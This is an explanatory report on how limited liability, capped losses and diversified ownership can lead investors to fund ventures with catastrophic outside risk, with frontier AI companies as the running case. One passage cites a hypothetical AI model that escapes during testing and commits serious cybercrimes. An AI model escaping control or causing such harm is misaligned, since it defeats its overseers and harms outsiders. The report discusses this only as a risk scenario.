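# Why investors may fund technology that could cause a catastrophe: capped losses, large gains and frontier AI

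## What does limited liability protect shareholders from, and who bears the rest?

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders do not pay a company's debts or damages beyond what they put in. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has an accident that does $10 billion of harm to people living nearby, and a court orders it to pay in full. The company hands over everything it has, its shares fall to zero, and its shareholders lose $1 billion. The victims bear the remaining $9 billion, or the state does if it pays for the hospitals and the clean-up. The victims ordinarily cannot recover that money from the shareholders, however rich some of them may be.

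Economists call harm external when it falls on people who neither own a company nor buy from it, and who weren't paid to accept the harm. Most of the United States has accepted limited liability since the mid-nineteenth century, according to *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991). Lawyers and economists still disagree about how much it encourages investment in dangerous ventures. The disagreement matters most when the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth, and it now extends to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models.

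### Lenders and strangers

A company raises money mainly by selling shares (equity) and by borrowing (debt). Lenders are owed fixed interest and their money back. Shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, so their gains have no ceiling, and in return they lose their money first. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) explains that a person who buys $100 of stock risks only that $100, as does a person who buys a $100 bond. Lenders have this protection whatever the borrower's legal form. A bank that lends $100 to a partnership may lose the $100 if the partners bury toxic waste and face an enormous clean-up bill, but it never has to contribute to the clean-up. A corporation gives its owners the same protection.

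Lenders can also protect themselves in advance. A bank can charge a dangerous business more interest, demand collateral (property it can seize if the borrower defaults), write limits on risk into the contract, or buy government bonds instead. Easterbrook and Fischel also count employees, suppliers and customers as voluntary creditors, because they choose to deal with the company and can ask for better terms if they doubt it will pay. On this view, the company has already paid all these people for the risk through interest, wages and prices, so limited liability takes nothing from them.

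A family living downwind of a chemical plant has made no such bargain. If the plant poisons them, they become tort claimants, people who sue over harm rather than a broken contract. They are also involuntary creditors, because the company owes them money although they never agreed to lend to it. Nobody can negotiate beforehand with everyone an accident might injure. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, describe a wider group who cannot adjust their terms, including creditors who have a contract but lack the information or bargaining power to improve it.

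*Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that lenders, by monitoring a company to protect their own money, will also protect outsiders. Suppose a company has $50 million of equity and $50 million of debt. Its shareholders bear the loss if its value falls from $100 million to $50 million, and its lenders bear the loss from $50 million to zero. Neither group loses anything more if the harm exceeds the company's value. If an accident that only ruins the company is as likely as one that also does massive harm to outsiders, lenders have no reason to charge more for the second, so the interest rate reflects the risk of bankruptcy but not the size of the disaster.

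### Who gets paid in a bankruptcy

Borrowing also reduces what victims can collect. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders (those with collateral) come first and shareholders come last. Tort claimants come in between and share what the secured lenders leave with the company's other general creditors, in proportion to their claims, as Hansmann and Kraakman explained in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991).

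Suppose the $1 billion company was financed with a $500 million secured bank loan, $200 million of unsecured bonds and $300 million from shareholders. After the accident, the bank recovers its $500 million in full. The remaining $500 million has to meet $10.2 billion in claims from the bondholders and victims, so each receives about 5 cents on the dollar. The bondholders get about $10 million and the victims about $490 million. If shareholders had supplied the whole $1 billion, the victims would have received roughly twice as much. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that limited liability, combined with this ranking of claims, gives companies a reason to borrow more than they otherwise would.

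The figures may overstate how much victims would recover, because they assume that the company's assets would still sell for $1 billion after the accident. A company whose value lies in its reputation or staff may have much less left to pay them.

Casey and Gurrea-Martinez report that countries rank tort victims' claims differently in a liquidation, though as far as they know shareholders come last everywhere. American law gives some claims priority over ordinary unsecured debts, including claims for death or injury caused by a drunk driver, according to the partial list in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Legislators could in principle give other victims higher priority, but even those ranked first could recover only what the company had left.

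### Subsidiaries as a second shield

Limited liability also protects shareholders that are themselves companies. A parent company can set up a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it owns, place its most dangerous work there and leave it little property. Victims of an accident can then claim only what the subsidiary has. The parent loses its investment in the subsidiary but keeps the rest of its business, and a second layer of limited liability protects the parent's own shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, acknowledge that if courts never intervened, a parent could collect the profits while things went well, let the subsidiary go bankrupt when they did not, and start another one with the same managers.

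Hansmann and Kraakman collected signs that firms were already organizing themselves this way. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies had moved risky activities into separate subsidiaries, and Philip Morris had openly said that one purpose of its holding company was to insulate it from liability. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to hire independent contractors to carry crude oil, which would keep liability for spills outside the firm altogether. Hansmann and Kraakman also cited Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew faster between 1967 and 1980 than the general trend would predict. This last finding is indirect evidence, because Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of large ones and how many were independent.

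### When courts make the owners pay

Judges can disregard the separation between a company and its owners, a step lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They tend to do so when owners misled creditors, mixed the company's money with their own, neglected corporate formalities or gave the company too little capital for its business. Shareholders also remain liable for harm they cause by their own conduct.

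Thompson examined 1,583 reported American decisions up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them. FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a law firm's review, gives rates for two later studies: about 32 percent for John Matheson's study of cases from 1990 to 2008, and about 49 percent for Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010), which covered 2,908 cases. Piercing can still be rare overall, because these rates count only disputes that reached a reported decision, and most disputes settle or never reach a court. Thompson warned against using his figure to estimate how often the question arises among companies in general.

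Only nine of his cases involved a company with publicly held shares, and the plaintiffs lost all nine. Every successful claim was against the owners of a closely held company, one with few shareholders, or against other companies in the same corporate group. Ordinary investors in listed companies have therefore faced almost no risk from this doctrine.

Studies disagree on whether accident victims do better than unpaid lenders. Thompson found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, which surprised scholars who had expected judges to favour people who could not protect themselves. Oh found the reverse in a larger sample. Neither result implies that a large loss is enough by itself to make owners liable. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, studied more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims, and judged that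 in around three-quarters of them the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or drained assets from the company. Owners who do neither, and who give the company a normal amount of capital for its business, will probably keep their protection even when the harm is many times what the company can pay.

### The case for the rule

Easterbrook and Fischel ask what would happen without limited liability, if each shareholder had to answer for all of a company's unpaid debts. A saver with one share in each of fifty companies could then lose her house to the debts of any one of them. Spreading money across many companies (diversification), which now makes an investor safer, would make her less safe, and she would do better to own shares in two or three companies and watch them constantly. She would also have to watch the other shareholders, because the richer they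 were, the less likely creditors would be to come to her. She would want to know whenever a wealthy shareholder moved his assets out of creditors' reach or sold his shares to someone poor.

Without limited liability, shares would also be harder to trade. A share would expose a rich owner to a larger possible bill than a poor owner, so the two would value it differently and no single market price could exist. Buyers who know nothing about a company could no longer rely, as they can today, on a price set by better-informed traders. Takeovers would become harder too, because the buyers with enough money to rescue a badly run company would have the most to lose by owning it. Managers would therefore have less reason to fear being replaced.

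The strongest part of the argument for limited liability is that without it, companies would turn down worthwhile but risky projects. A new product may have a good chance of failing and still be worth developing, because the expected gains exceed the expected costs. Diversified owners with capped losses can let managers try many such projects. Owners who faced personal ruin would want managers to refuse them, and everyone who might have benefited would lose out. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that the real benefit of limited liability is the larger pool of money available for these projects.

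They accept that firms with limited liability will sometimes take on too much risk because involuntary creditors, the outsiders they harm, bear part of it, but they make two replies. First, abolishing limited liability would not remove the problem. Under any rule, a person or firm without enough assets is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Second, companies have reasons to insure for more than their own capital. Managers and employees want protection against bankruptcy because they cannot spread their careers over many firms as investors spread their money. The insurer can then inspect the company and charge more for dangerous conduct, which substitutes for the bargain that the company and its victims never made.

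This argument is persuasive for a trucking company but much weaker for a catastrophe. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves acknowledge that policies exclude very large losses, that insurers may offer no cover where many losses would occur together, and that a firm facing extremely large liabilities may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to insure. They also take the survival of limited liability as evidence of its worth, since companies and lenders can contract around it but seldom do, except in small firms. That shows only that limited liability suits the people who sign those contracts, who do not include the plant's neighbours.

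Large businesses may need the protection less than the theory implies. Simkovic notes that American Express operated without it until the 1960s, and that two studies of the change from unlimited to limited liability, one of American Express and one of California companies, found little evidence that shareholders gained. He adds that modern companies may face much larger damages claims, so this history may not apply to them. Under one of several proposed reforms, each shareholder would owe only a share of the excess damages in proportion to their holding. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this would eliminate many of the trading problems.

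### The complaint that the rule is a subsidy

Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, calls the protection a "hefty legal subsidy" in Social Europe's *Limited liability is causing unlimited harm* (2020). She argues that share prices, which are supposed to reflect risk, cannot reflect harm that shareholders will never have to pay for. Her examples include the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, and the two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people. She contrasts the $43 billion that Boeing's shareholders received through share buybacks between 2013 and 2019 with a $50 million fund for the victims' families.

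The Boeing case fits her conclusion, but the cap on shareholders' losses does not explain why the $50 million fund was small, because Boeing stayed solvent and could have paid far more. Simkovic's partial answer is that the cap can protect shareholders even without a bankruptcy. Victims and regulators who expect a company to collapse under a full claim may settle for less or not sue at all. A company can also sell its assets, distribute the money to its owners and dissolve before anyone discovers the harm.

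Simkovic compares limited liability to an insurance policy with no premium and no upper limit, covering dangers nobody has yet measured. No private insurer would sell such a policy at any price. He concedes that the size of the resulting transfer is hard to establish. The largest estimate he cites, by the accountant Ralph Estes, put the social costs of American business at $2.6 trillion in 1994, which, adjusted for inflation, would exceed 20 percent of US output in 2017. But nearly half of that came from price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising, and Estes counted businesses of every legal form, including those that could have paid for the harm they caused. His total therefore gives an idea of how much harm business does to others, but very little idea of how much of that harm limited liability causes.

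The disagreement is therefore more about particular ventures than about the rule itself. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that a hazardous company can be worth owning even when its value to society, counting the harm to people it may injure, is negative. For most companies, the possible damage is small enough for the firm or its insurer to cover, so the owners' interest stays fairly close to the public's. The two interests diverge when the damage could be many times what the firm and its insurers could pay. The question for the rest of this report is when that gap leads owners to fund something that society would refuse if it had to bear all the costs and could decide.

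## How does a capped loss make a dangerous venture worth funding?

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a new company that has a 10 percent chance of success. If it fails, they lose their money and nobody else is harmed. If it succeeds, it will be worth $300 billion, but it will then have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of harm to outsiders. After such an accident, the investors would lose the whole company to the outsiders' claims. The overall chance of the accident is 1 percent.

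The investors therefore have a 9 percent chance of keeping a $300 billion company and a 91 percent chance of ending with nothing. On average they receive $27 billion, which is $17 billion more than they put in. The accident has a 1 percent chance of happening. It would cost outsiders $5 trillion, and they would recover only $300 billion of that from the company, so their average loss is $47 billion. Investors and outsiders together lose $30 billion on average.

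| Expected value, $ billion | Owners | Outsiders | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Success without an accident (9%) | +27 | 0 | +27 |
| Success followed by the accident (1%) | 0 | −47 | −47 |
| Total | +17 | −47 | −30 |

The owners' $17 billion would be the same whether the accident did $300 billion of harm or $50 trillion. For society, the venture is worth funding only if the accident would do less than $2 trillion of harm. Bakker and de Weijs (2025) use the same kind of calculation in *Limited Liability through the Lens of Expected Value Analysis* to show how limited liability moves risks and costs from shareholders to other people. The table leaves out customers' gains from the company's products, which could change the answer for society. It also leaves out any harm the accident might do to the investors themselves.

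### Why the owners spend too little on safety

The general form of this result comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes and p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident does harm L, society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

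x + p(x) · L

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets A cannot pay more than A. If its owners care only about their average return, they choose x to minimise

x + p(x) · min(A, L)

where min(A, L) means the smaller of the two. When the company can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are identical. Once L exceeds A, the owners ignore the excess. As Shavell puts it, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

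The owners add precautions until another dollar spent on safety would reduce their own expected loss by less than a dollar. In the example, cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $3 billion to them and $50 billion to society. Suppose a $3 billion safety measure would halve the 1 percent chance. The owners would refuse it because it would save them only $1.5 billion on average, even though it would save society $25 billion.

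Shavell distinguishes two mistakes, taking too little care and engaging in the activity at all. He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, and then trains its operators badly. Making a company take more care may not stop it from engaging in an activity it should avoid. If a regulator forced the company in the earlier example to adopt the safety measure, society would still expect to lose $8 billion on the venture, and the owners would still expect to gain $15.5 billion.

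These results assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the other main rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that too little care is less of a problem under negligence, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability completely instead of just making it less likely. If the courts made the $3 billion measure the standard, owners who adopted it would keep their $300 billion company even after an accident. The measure would then be worth $3 billion to them, twice as much as before and exactly what it costs. But they would pay for none of the harm, and they would have just as much reason to fund the venture.

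Negligence also works only if courts know which precautions to require. Simkovic argues that people inside an industry usually learn about its dangers before regulators and the public do. Many tobacco company scientists believed as early as the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in 1999 the industry still publicly denied that anyone had proved it. With a new technology, a court may have no standard to apply until after the first disaster.

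Shavell's model also weakens Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that companies will insure for more than their own capital. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability insurance, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Owners who care only about their average return will not buy such a policy even at a fair price. Cautious owners will buy it only if their assets are above a certain level.

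*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that limited assets can also act as a subsidy for safety spending. Victims can't take money that a company has already spent on precautions, so its owners don't bear the full cost of those precautions. In theory this could even lead to too much care. But the effect is small for rare catastrophes, because the owners get the subsidy only if the accident happens. If the chance of an accident is one in a hundred, the subsidy reduces the expected cost of a precaution by about 1 percent.

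### Shares as an option

Limited liability also gives owners a reason to prefer a wider spread of outcomes. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1974 that the shares of an indebted company can be valued as an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. If the company is worth V and owes its lenders D, the shareholders can pay D and keep the rest, or walk away and let the lenders have the company. Their shares are worth max(V − D, 0), the larger of V − D and zero.

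Suppose a company owes $100 million and can choose between two plans. The safe plan will make the company worth $110 million, leaving $10 million for the shareholders. The risky plan has equal chances of making it worth $160 million or $40 million, an average of $100 million, so it is the worse plan for the company. But it is better for the shareholders, who get $60 million if it works and nothing if it fails, an average of $30 million. They don't have to repay the shortfall if it fails, so the lenders can expect only $70 million of their $100 million on average. Economists call it risk-shifting when owners choose a riskier course because they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses.

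Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked what such conflicts cost and who pays for them. They argued that a manager who has borrowed money and sold some of the shares to outsiders will run the company in a way that makes it worth less in total than if he owned all of it. Lenders can see this coming, which makes outside money more expensive, as Povel and Raith (2004) note in describing the research that followed. Owners therefore have a reason to limit their own freedom to take risks. Jensen and Meckling used their theory to explain why companies would themselves suggest the limits on risk that lenders write into loans.

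The owners hold the same kind of option against people who might suffer an accident, and no loan contract limits how they use it. Suppose the successful $300 billion company can choose between two designs for its product. The first will certainly do $100 billion of harm, which the company will have to pay for, leaving the owners with $200 billion. The second has a one-in-ten chance of doing $5 trillion of harm and otherwise does none. The owners prefer the second design because they can expect to keep $270 billion, even though its expected harm is five times as large. A duty to pay damages is much better at discouraging frequent, affordable harm than rare harm that no company could pay for.

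### A successful company has more to lose

The owners refused the $3 billion safety measure before they knew whether the company would succeed. If they can wait until it has succeeded, they will buy the measure. The company is then worth $300 billion unless the accident happens, and the chance of the accident is now 10 percent. The measure halves that chance, which saves the owners $15 billion on average, so they are willing to pay $3 billion for it.

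Most of what they are protecting is the company's future profits, which economists call its franchise value. In Shavell's model, a company can lose only the assets it has now. Trout describes a later model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt company also lose the profits it would have made. The prospect of losing those profits can make owners more careful than society would want. Suppose a company owns $20 billion of property and expects future profits worth $280 billion, but cannot borrow against those profits. An accident that does $50 billion of harm could bankrupt it and cost its owners $300 billion, six times the harm.

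Franchise value is therefore a serious restraint on moderate accidents but a much weaker one on catastrophes. The owners in the example would still refuse to pay $20 billion for the same reduction in risk, although it would now be worth $250 billion to society. A company can postpone hiring more inspectors until it is valuable, but if its safety depends on the product's initial design, its owners make that choice when they have the least to lose.

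Managers may be more cautious than shareholders because their careers depend on one company. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that when people dislike risk, some who could not pay for all the harm they might cause will spend more on care than some who could. In the example, though, this caution has little effect on safety at the start. The safety measure would reduce a founder's chance of ruin only from 91 percent to 90.5 percent, because almost all of that chance comes from ordinary business failure. A founder who fears ruin therefore has a good reason not to start the company, but very little reason to buy the safety measure. After success, the same measure would cut the chance of ruin from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the founder would have a much stronger reason to buy it.

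People can also persuade themselves that a risk is small. In an experiment in *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2025), participants whose losses were capped formed beliefs that justified taking too much risk. A manager who profits from a dangerous project may come to believe that it is safe, and so not think of it as a gamble with other people's lives.

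Customers also give companies some reason to make products safer, mainly when the customers themselves are in danger. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, distinguishes accidents that injure a product's buyers from those that injure outsiders. Buyers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or go elsewhere. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Trout contrasts this with a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before any customer has used it. Preventing that would not make the product noticeably better for buyers.

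A disaster could still drive customers away from the whole industry, but rival companies would bear part of that loss. Trout argues that this gives each company a reason to rely on the others' caution while taking less care itself. Lenders don't correct this, because their losses also stop once the company is ruined.

### Gambling near failure

Owners have the least reason to be careful when their shares are already close to worthless. If a company with $2 billion left and $5 billion in debt closes now, the lenders receive $2 billion and the shareholders get nothing. Suppose it can instead spend the $2 billion on a project that has a 5 percent chance of returning $20 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The project is worth $1 billion on average, half of what it costs. But it gives the shareholders a 5 percent chance of keeping $15 billion after repaying the debt, which is worth $750 million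 to them, so they want to try it. An added 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that wiped out the company would reduce the value of their gamble by only $7.5 million, however many people it hurt.

In Evans and Gilpatric's model, how much owners spend on care depends on which kind of bankruptcy they fear most. If they mainly fear being sued after an accident, they spend more. If they mainly fear running out of money because business is bad, they spend even less than Shavell's model would predict, since every dollar spent on safety brings that bankruptcy closer. Trout notes that studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low operating margins, although tight budgets could explain this without any deliberate gamble.

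A company without debt can face a similar choice. Suppose the new company in the first example has $3 billion to spare before it knows whether it will succeed. It could buy the safety measure, which is worth $1.5 billion to the owners, or spend the money on raising its chance of success from 10 to 12 percent, which is worth $5.4 billion to them. The owners will prefer the second choice, even though it adds $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders because more successes mean more accidents.

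Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in roughly this position. They spend heavily, need rapid growth to keep their investors, and probably see falling behind a competitor as a more immediate threat than a rare disaster. He concludes that this race distorts their decisions at least as much as their inability to pay for the harm they might cause does. For example, he guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

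He may be right about a harm of $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. But we can infer little from that about a harm 250 times as large. The race and the capped loss also reinforce each other. Because the owners' loss is capped, losing the race costs them about as much as causing a catastrophe. If they had to pay for all the harm, winning with a dangerous product could be worse for them than losing.

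### Expecting a rescue

An expected bailout raises the owners' return in the worst case. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. If the state pays only the victims, the owners in the example still lose the whole company, so their calculation doesn't change. If the state keeps the company alive and the owners expect to keep $100 billion of its value, they have only $200 billion at stake, and the value of the safety measure to them falls from $1.5 billion to $1 billion.

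A lender who expects the government to repay a loan if the borrower fails also has less reason to charge a risky borrower more interest or to restrict what the borrower does. This is true even if the shareholders would lose everything.

Simkovic describes how governments have tended to respond to new dangers. At first the losses are too small to attract much attention, and the people closest to the danger can shift it onto others. When the losses grow, the state pays for relief, either openly or through its ordinary spending on health and disability. The cost eventually creates pressure for regulation or compulsory insurance. Early investors can therefore take their profits before the industry has to pay for the risk.

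### When customers gain more than the owners

The calculation so far leaves out the benefit to customers. A successful company rarely captures all the value it creates, because many customers would have paid more than the price. If each success gave customers an extra $300 billion of benefit, society would break even on the venture in the example. With a larger benefit, the venture would be worth funding despite the accident risk.

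Hou (2023), in *Limited Liability*, a draft paper by a finance researcher at Cambridge, builds a model around this possibility. A company chooses how much to produce, Q, and how much care to take, s, where s is the probability that no accident happens. Production creates total benefits F(Q), care costs C(s) per unit, and an accident does harm d per unit. Society wants the company to maximise

F(Q) − C(s)Q − (1 − s)Qd

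but the company receives only a fraction μ of the benefits and pays only a fraction λ of the harm, so it maximises

μF(Q) − C(s)Q − (1 − s)λQd.

If λ is 1, the company pays for all the harm and takes the right amount of care. But unless it also receives all the benefits, it produces too little, because it bears the full cost of each extra unit and gets only part of the gain. Reducing λ makes the company produce more and take less care. When outsiders receive a large share of the benefits, the best available rule may therefore make the company pay for only part of the harm.

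For the $10 billion venture, limited liability can be better for society than full liability, though much worse than funding the venture with the safety measure. Suppose each success benefits customers by $400 billion, or $40 billion on average once failures are counted. If the company adopted the safety measure, society would gain $32 billion. With limited liability, the owners fund the venture but refuse the measure, and society gains $10 billion. If the owners had to pay for all the harm, they would expect to lose money even with the measure, so they wouldn't fund the venture and society would gain nothing.

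Hou finds that the case for limited liability weakens as the possible harm grows. In one of her numerical examples, limited liability gives the better result when each unit can do 6 units of damage, but full liability is more efficient when each can do 12. Competition also weakens the case, because when one of many competitors produces less, the others can supply most of the difference, whereas a monopolist's customers may have to go without. With enough competitors, making companies pay for all the harm improves care without much loss of output, while limited liability leads to too much production and too little care. Hou therefore favours limited liability for natural monopolies, but not for companies in industries that newcomers can easily enter.

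Hou's model fits delivery vans, one of her own examples, better than it fits a catastrophe. It assumes that harm rises in proportion to output, whereas a single product could cause a $5 trillion accident. Full liability also requires owners who can pay, as she acknowledges, and hardly any group of investors could pay $5 trillion. She suggests that a company with limited liability should own more of its equipment instead of renting it, so that victims have something to claim. In a competitive market, this would bring the owners' choices closer to what society wants, but only if the equipment is worth a meaningful fraction of the harm.

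## Does owning many companies make shareholders more or less willing to risk a catastrophe?

The calculations so far assume that a company's owners own nothing else, but many shareholders hold small stakes in hundreds or thousands of companies, often through index funds, which buy every share on a published list. These funds owned about 14 percent of the US stock market in 2020, twice their share in 2010, according to *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023). Diversified shareholders have a reason to accept more risk because they lose little if one company collapses. But they also have a reason to be cautious, since they own many of the other businesses that a catastrophe would damage.

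### Spreading the risk

Idiosyncratic risk is risk peculiar to one company, such as a failed product or a factory fire. Suppose a company has equal chances of tripling its investors' money and losing all of it. Someone who puts $1 million into that company alone has a 50 percent chance of losing everything. Someone who puts $10,000 into each of 100 such companies, whose results are unrelated, has about a 96 percent chance of finishing with between $1.2 million and $1.8 million. Both investors can expect $1.5 million on average, but the second has removed most of the risk.

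Diversified shareholders therefore want a company to take all bets with a positive expected return, even those that will probably fail. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) describes how American companies and courts try to overcome managers' greater caution. Stock options pay managers when the share price rises and cost them nothing when it falls. The business judgment rule protects directors from shareholder lawsuits over decisions they made honestly and on adequate information, even if the results were terrible. In a 1996 case, a Delaware judge wrote that shareholders "don't want (or shouldn't rationally want) directors to be risk averse".

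The $10 billion venture in the previous section had a 91 percent chance of leaving its owners with nothing. A family with its whole fortune at stake might refuse to fund it for that reason alone, although the average gain was $17 billion. A pension fund investing a thousandth of its money would have much less reason to refuse. The family's caution would also have protected outsiders from the accident, even if the family never thought about them, and diversification removes that protection.

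### The venture capital version

Venture capital funds raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy people, and use it to buy stakes in young companies. They typically lose money on many of these stakes and make most of their profit from a few very large successes.

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Each company can follow a steady plan that makes the fund's stake worth $30 million, or a bold plan with a 5 percent chance of making it worth $1 billion and a 95 percent chance of making it worthless. The fund prefers the bold plans because they would return $1 billion on average, compared with $600 million for the steady plans, even though each company would probably fail. A founder who would be rich under the steady plan may well prefer it.

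If each bold plan independently has a 5 percent chance of success, a venture fund that backs 20 of them has a 36 percent chance that all fail. For a pension fund that invests in five such venture funds, and so has a share in 100 different plans, that chance is only about 0.6 percent. Investors in venture funds can therefore accept even longer odds than the funds' managers can.

If each success brings a 10 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the company and does $50 billion of harm to outsiders, the average value of the fund's stake under the bold plan falls from $50 million to $45 million. That is still much better than $30 million. The average harm to outsiders, before any compensation, is $250 million per company, and the fund has no financial reason to count it.

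This reasoning holds only if the companies' fortunes are unrelated. If an accident at one AI company led governments to restrict all the others, a fund that had spread its money across 20 of them could still lose most of it at once.

### Owning the companies that get hurt

Systematic risk is the risk that remains however many companies an investor owns shares in, such as the risk of a recession. Armour and Gordon argue that a single company can have a large effect on this risk if its failure would damage much of the economy, as a big bank's failure can. Investors usually assume that no single company has much effect on it.

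They imagine a bank with $1 million of equity, half owned by its manager and half by diversified shareholders who also have $100 million in other companies. The manager is considering a strategy with a 90 percent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of destroying the bank. On average the bank's owners would gain about $200,000, so the manager can expect $100,000 and wants to go ahead. But the bank's failure would also reduce the value of the other companies by 10 percent. The diversified shareholders can therefore expect to gain $100,000 on the bank and lose $1 million on their other investments, a net loss of $900,000.

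In this case, diversified shareholders want less risk than the manager does, which reverses the usual conflict. Armour and Gordon cite studies of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks lost more when their chief executives had stronger incentives to raise the share price. This finding fits their theory, though other differences between the banks could also explain it.

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) applies similar reasoning to climate change. She imagines that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forces the oil companies Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and that their shares fall by 20 percent as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. Using a standard economic model of the climate, Condon estimates that it would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio, so it would gain $3.4 billion overall.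 She acknowledges that this is an oversimplification.

Investors who own shares across almost the whole economy are often called universal owners. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2021) gives that name to a policy in which these investors use their influence over companies to reduce dangers to the whole market. They have reason to do this even with limited liability, because it doesn't protect them if their other shares lose value.

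### Which losses reach the portfolio?

Suppose that deploying a new system faster would add $100 billion to an AI company's value, after allowing for the company's own possible losses, but create a 1 percent chance of destroying $20 trillion of value elsewhere. The table shows the result for an investor who owns every share in every listed company, depending on how much of the harm falls on those companies.

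| Expected value, $ billion | All $20 trillion falls on listed companies | $5 trillion falls on listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the AI company | +100 | +100 |
| Loss to other listed companies | −200 | −50 |
| Total for the investor | −100 | +50 |
| Loss to everyone else | 0 | −150 |
| Total for society | −100 | −100 |

The investor objects if all the harm falls on listed companies and approves if only a quarter of it does, although society loses the same amount either way. The choice changes when listed companies bear $10 trillion, half of the harm. An investor who owned 1 percent of every company would have a hundredth of these gains and losses and would make the same choices.

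Public companies may bear only about a quarter of the damage from a disaster. Tallarita cites an estimate that they contributed slightly more than 25 percent of US output in 2019. If the damage were proportional to output, they would bear about $5 trillion of the $20 trillion. This is only a rough guide, because a failure that spread through payment systems or cloud computing might hit large companies harder than small ones.

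Harm to people who own no shares affects an investor's calculation only when it also reduces companies' profits. A disaster that killed many poor people could therefore cost a portfolio less than one that closed a few large businesses. Portfolios also depend little on some regions. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its output, but Tallarita found that they provided only 8 percent of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

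He also argues that investors care too little about distant harm. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of the world economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150. At the 2 percent annual discount rate that many climate economists recommend, it would pay up to $809 million in 2023 to do so. At the stock market's typical rate of 7 percent, it would pay only about $2 million. This objection is much weaker for an AI catastrophe that could happen soon. If the damage were five years away, the fund would count 71 percent of the loss at the 7 percent rate and 91 percent at the 2 percent rate.

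The table may understate the investor's reasons to object. Armour and Gordon point out that investors demand extra compensation for market-wide risk, so a dollar lost in a general crash may matter more to them than a dollar gained in a normal year. If the lost dollar mattered twice as much, the expected loss of $50 billion would count as $100 billion, and the investor in the second column would be indifferent.

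Some of the AI company's gain may also come from its rivals. Suppose $80 billion of the $100 billion would otherwise have gone to other listed AI companies. An investor who owned them all would gain only $20 billion from the faster deployment, and would object even if just $5 trillion of the harm fell on listed companies. Diversified owners therefore have a financial reason to want AI companies to stop racing each other, and the companies' founders mostly lack that reason. But shared owners might break competition law if they arranged for rivals to slow down together. ECGI's *The battle for investor influence* reports that Condon later listed antitrust scrutiny among the limits on what universal owners can do.

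Few investors own the same fraction of every company. Someone with 5 percent of the AI company and 1 percent of all the others would gain $5 billion from faster deployment and expect to lose at most $2 billion, so they would approve it even in the first column's scenario. An early investor or founder whose wealth is mainly in the AI company would be even more willing to approve it.

### Objecting to a risk and still buying the shares

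A diversified investor who thinks a company is dangerous may still want to own it. In Armour and Gordon's example, the diversified shareholders expect to lose $900,000 if they hold shares in the bank. If they sold those shares at today's price and the bank took the risk anyway, they would expect to lose $1 million, because they would still suffer from the crash but would not share in the profits. The bank's share price can therefore rise as the bank becomes more dangerous.

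The same is true of the AI company. In the first column, an investor with 1 percent of the market can expect to lose $1 billion from faster deployment, but refusing to buy the AI company's shares will not stop the deployment. Investors will therefore keep funding the company even if every diversified investor would prefer it to slow down. To prevent the harm, diversified investors have to change what the company does by voting, replacing directors or pressing managers.

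Fund managers have little reason to pay for such a campaign, because clients compare them with other managers and a safer market helps every manager's funds alike. Armour and Gordon add that the investors who do pay for campaigns usually hold a large stake in one company and profit by raising its share price. These investors would push the AI company towards faster deployment.

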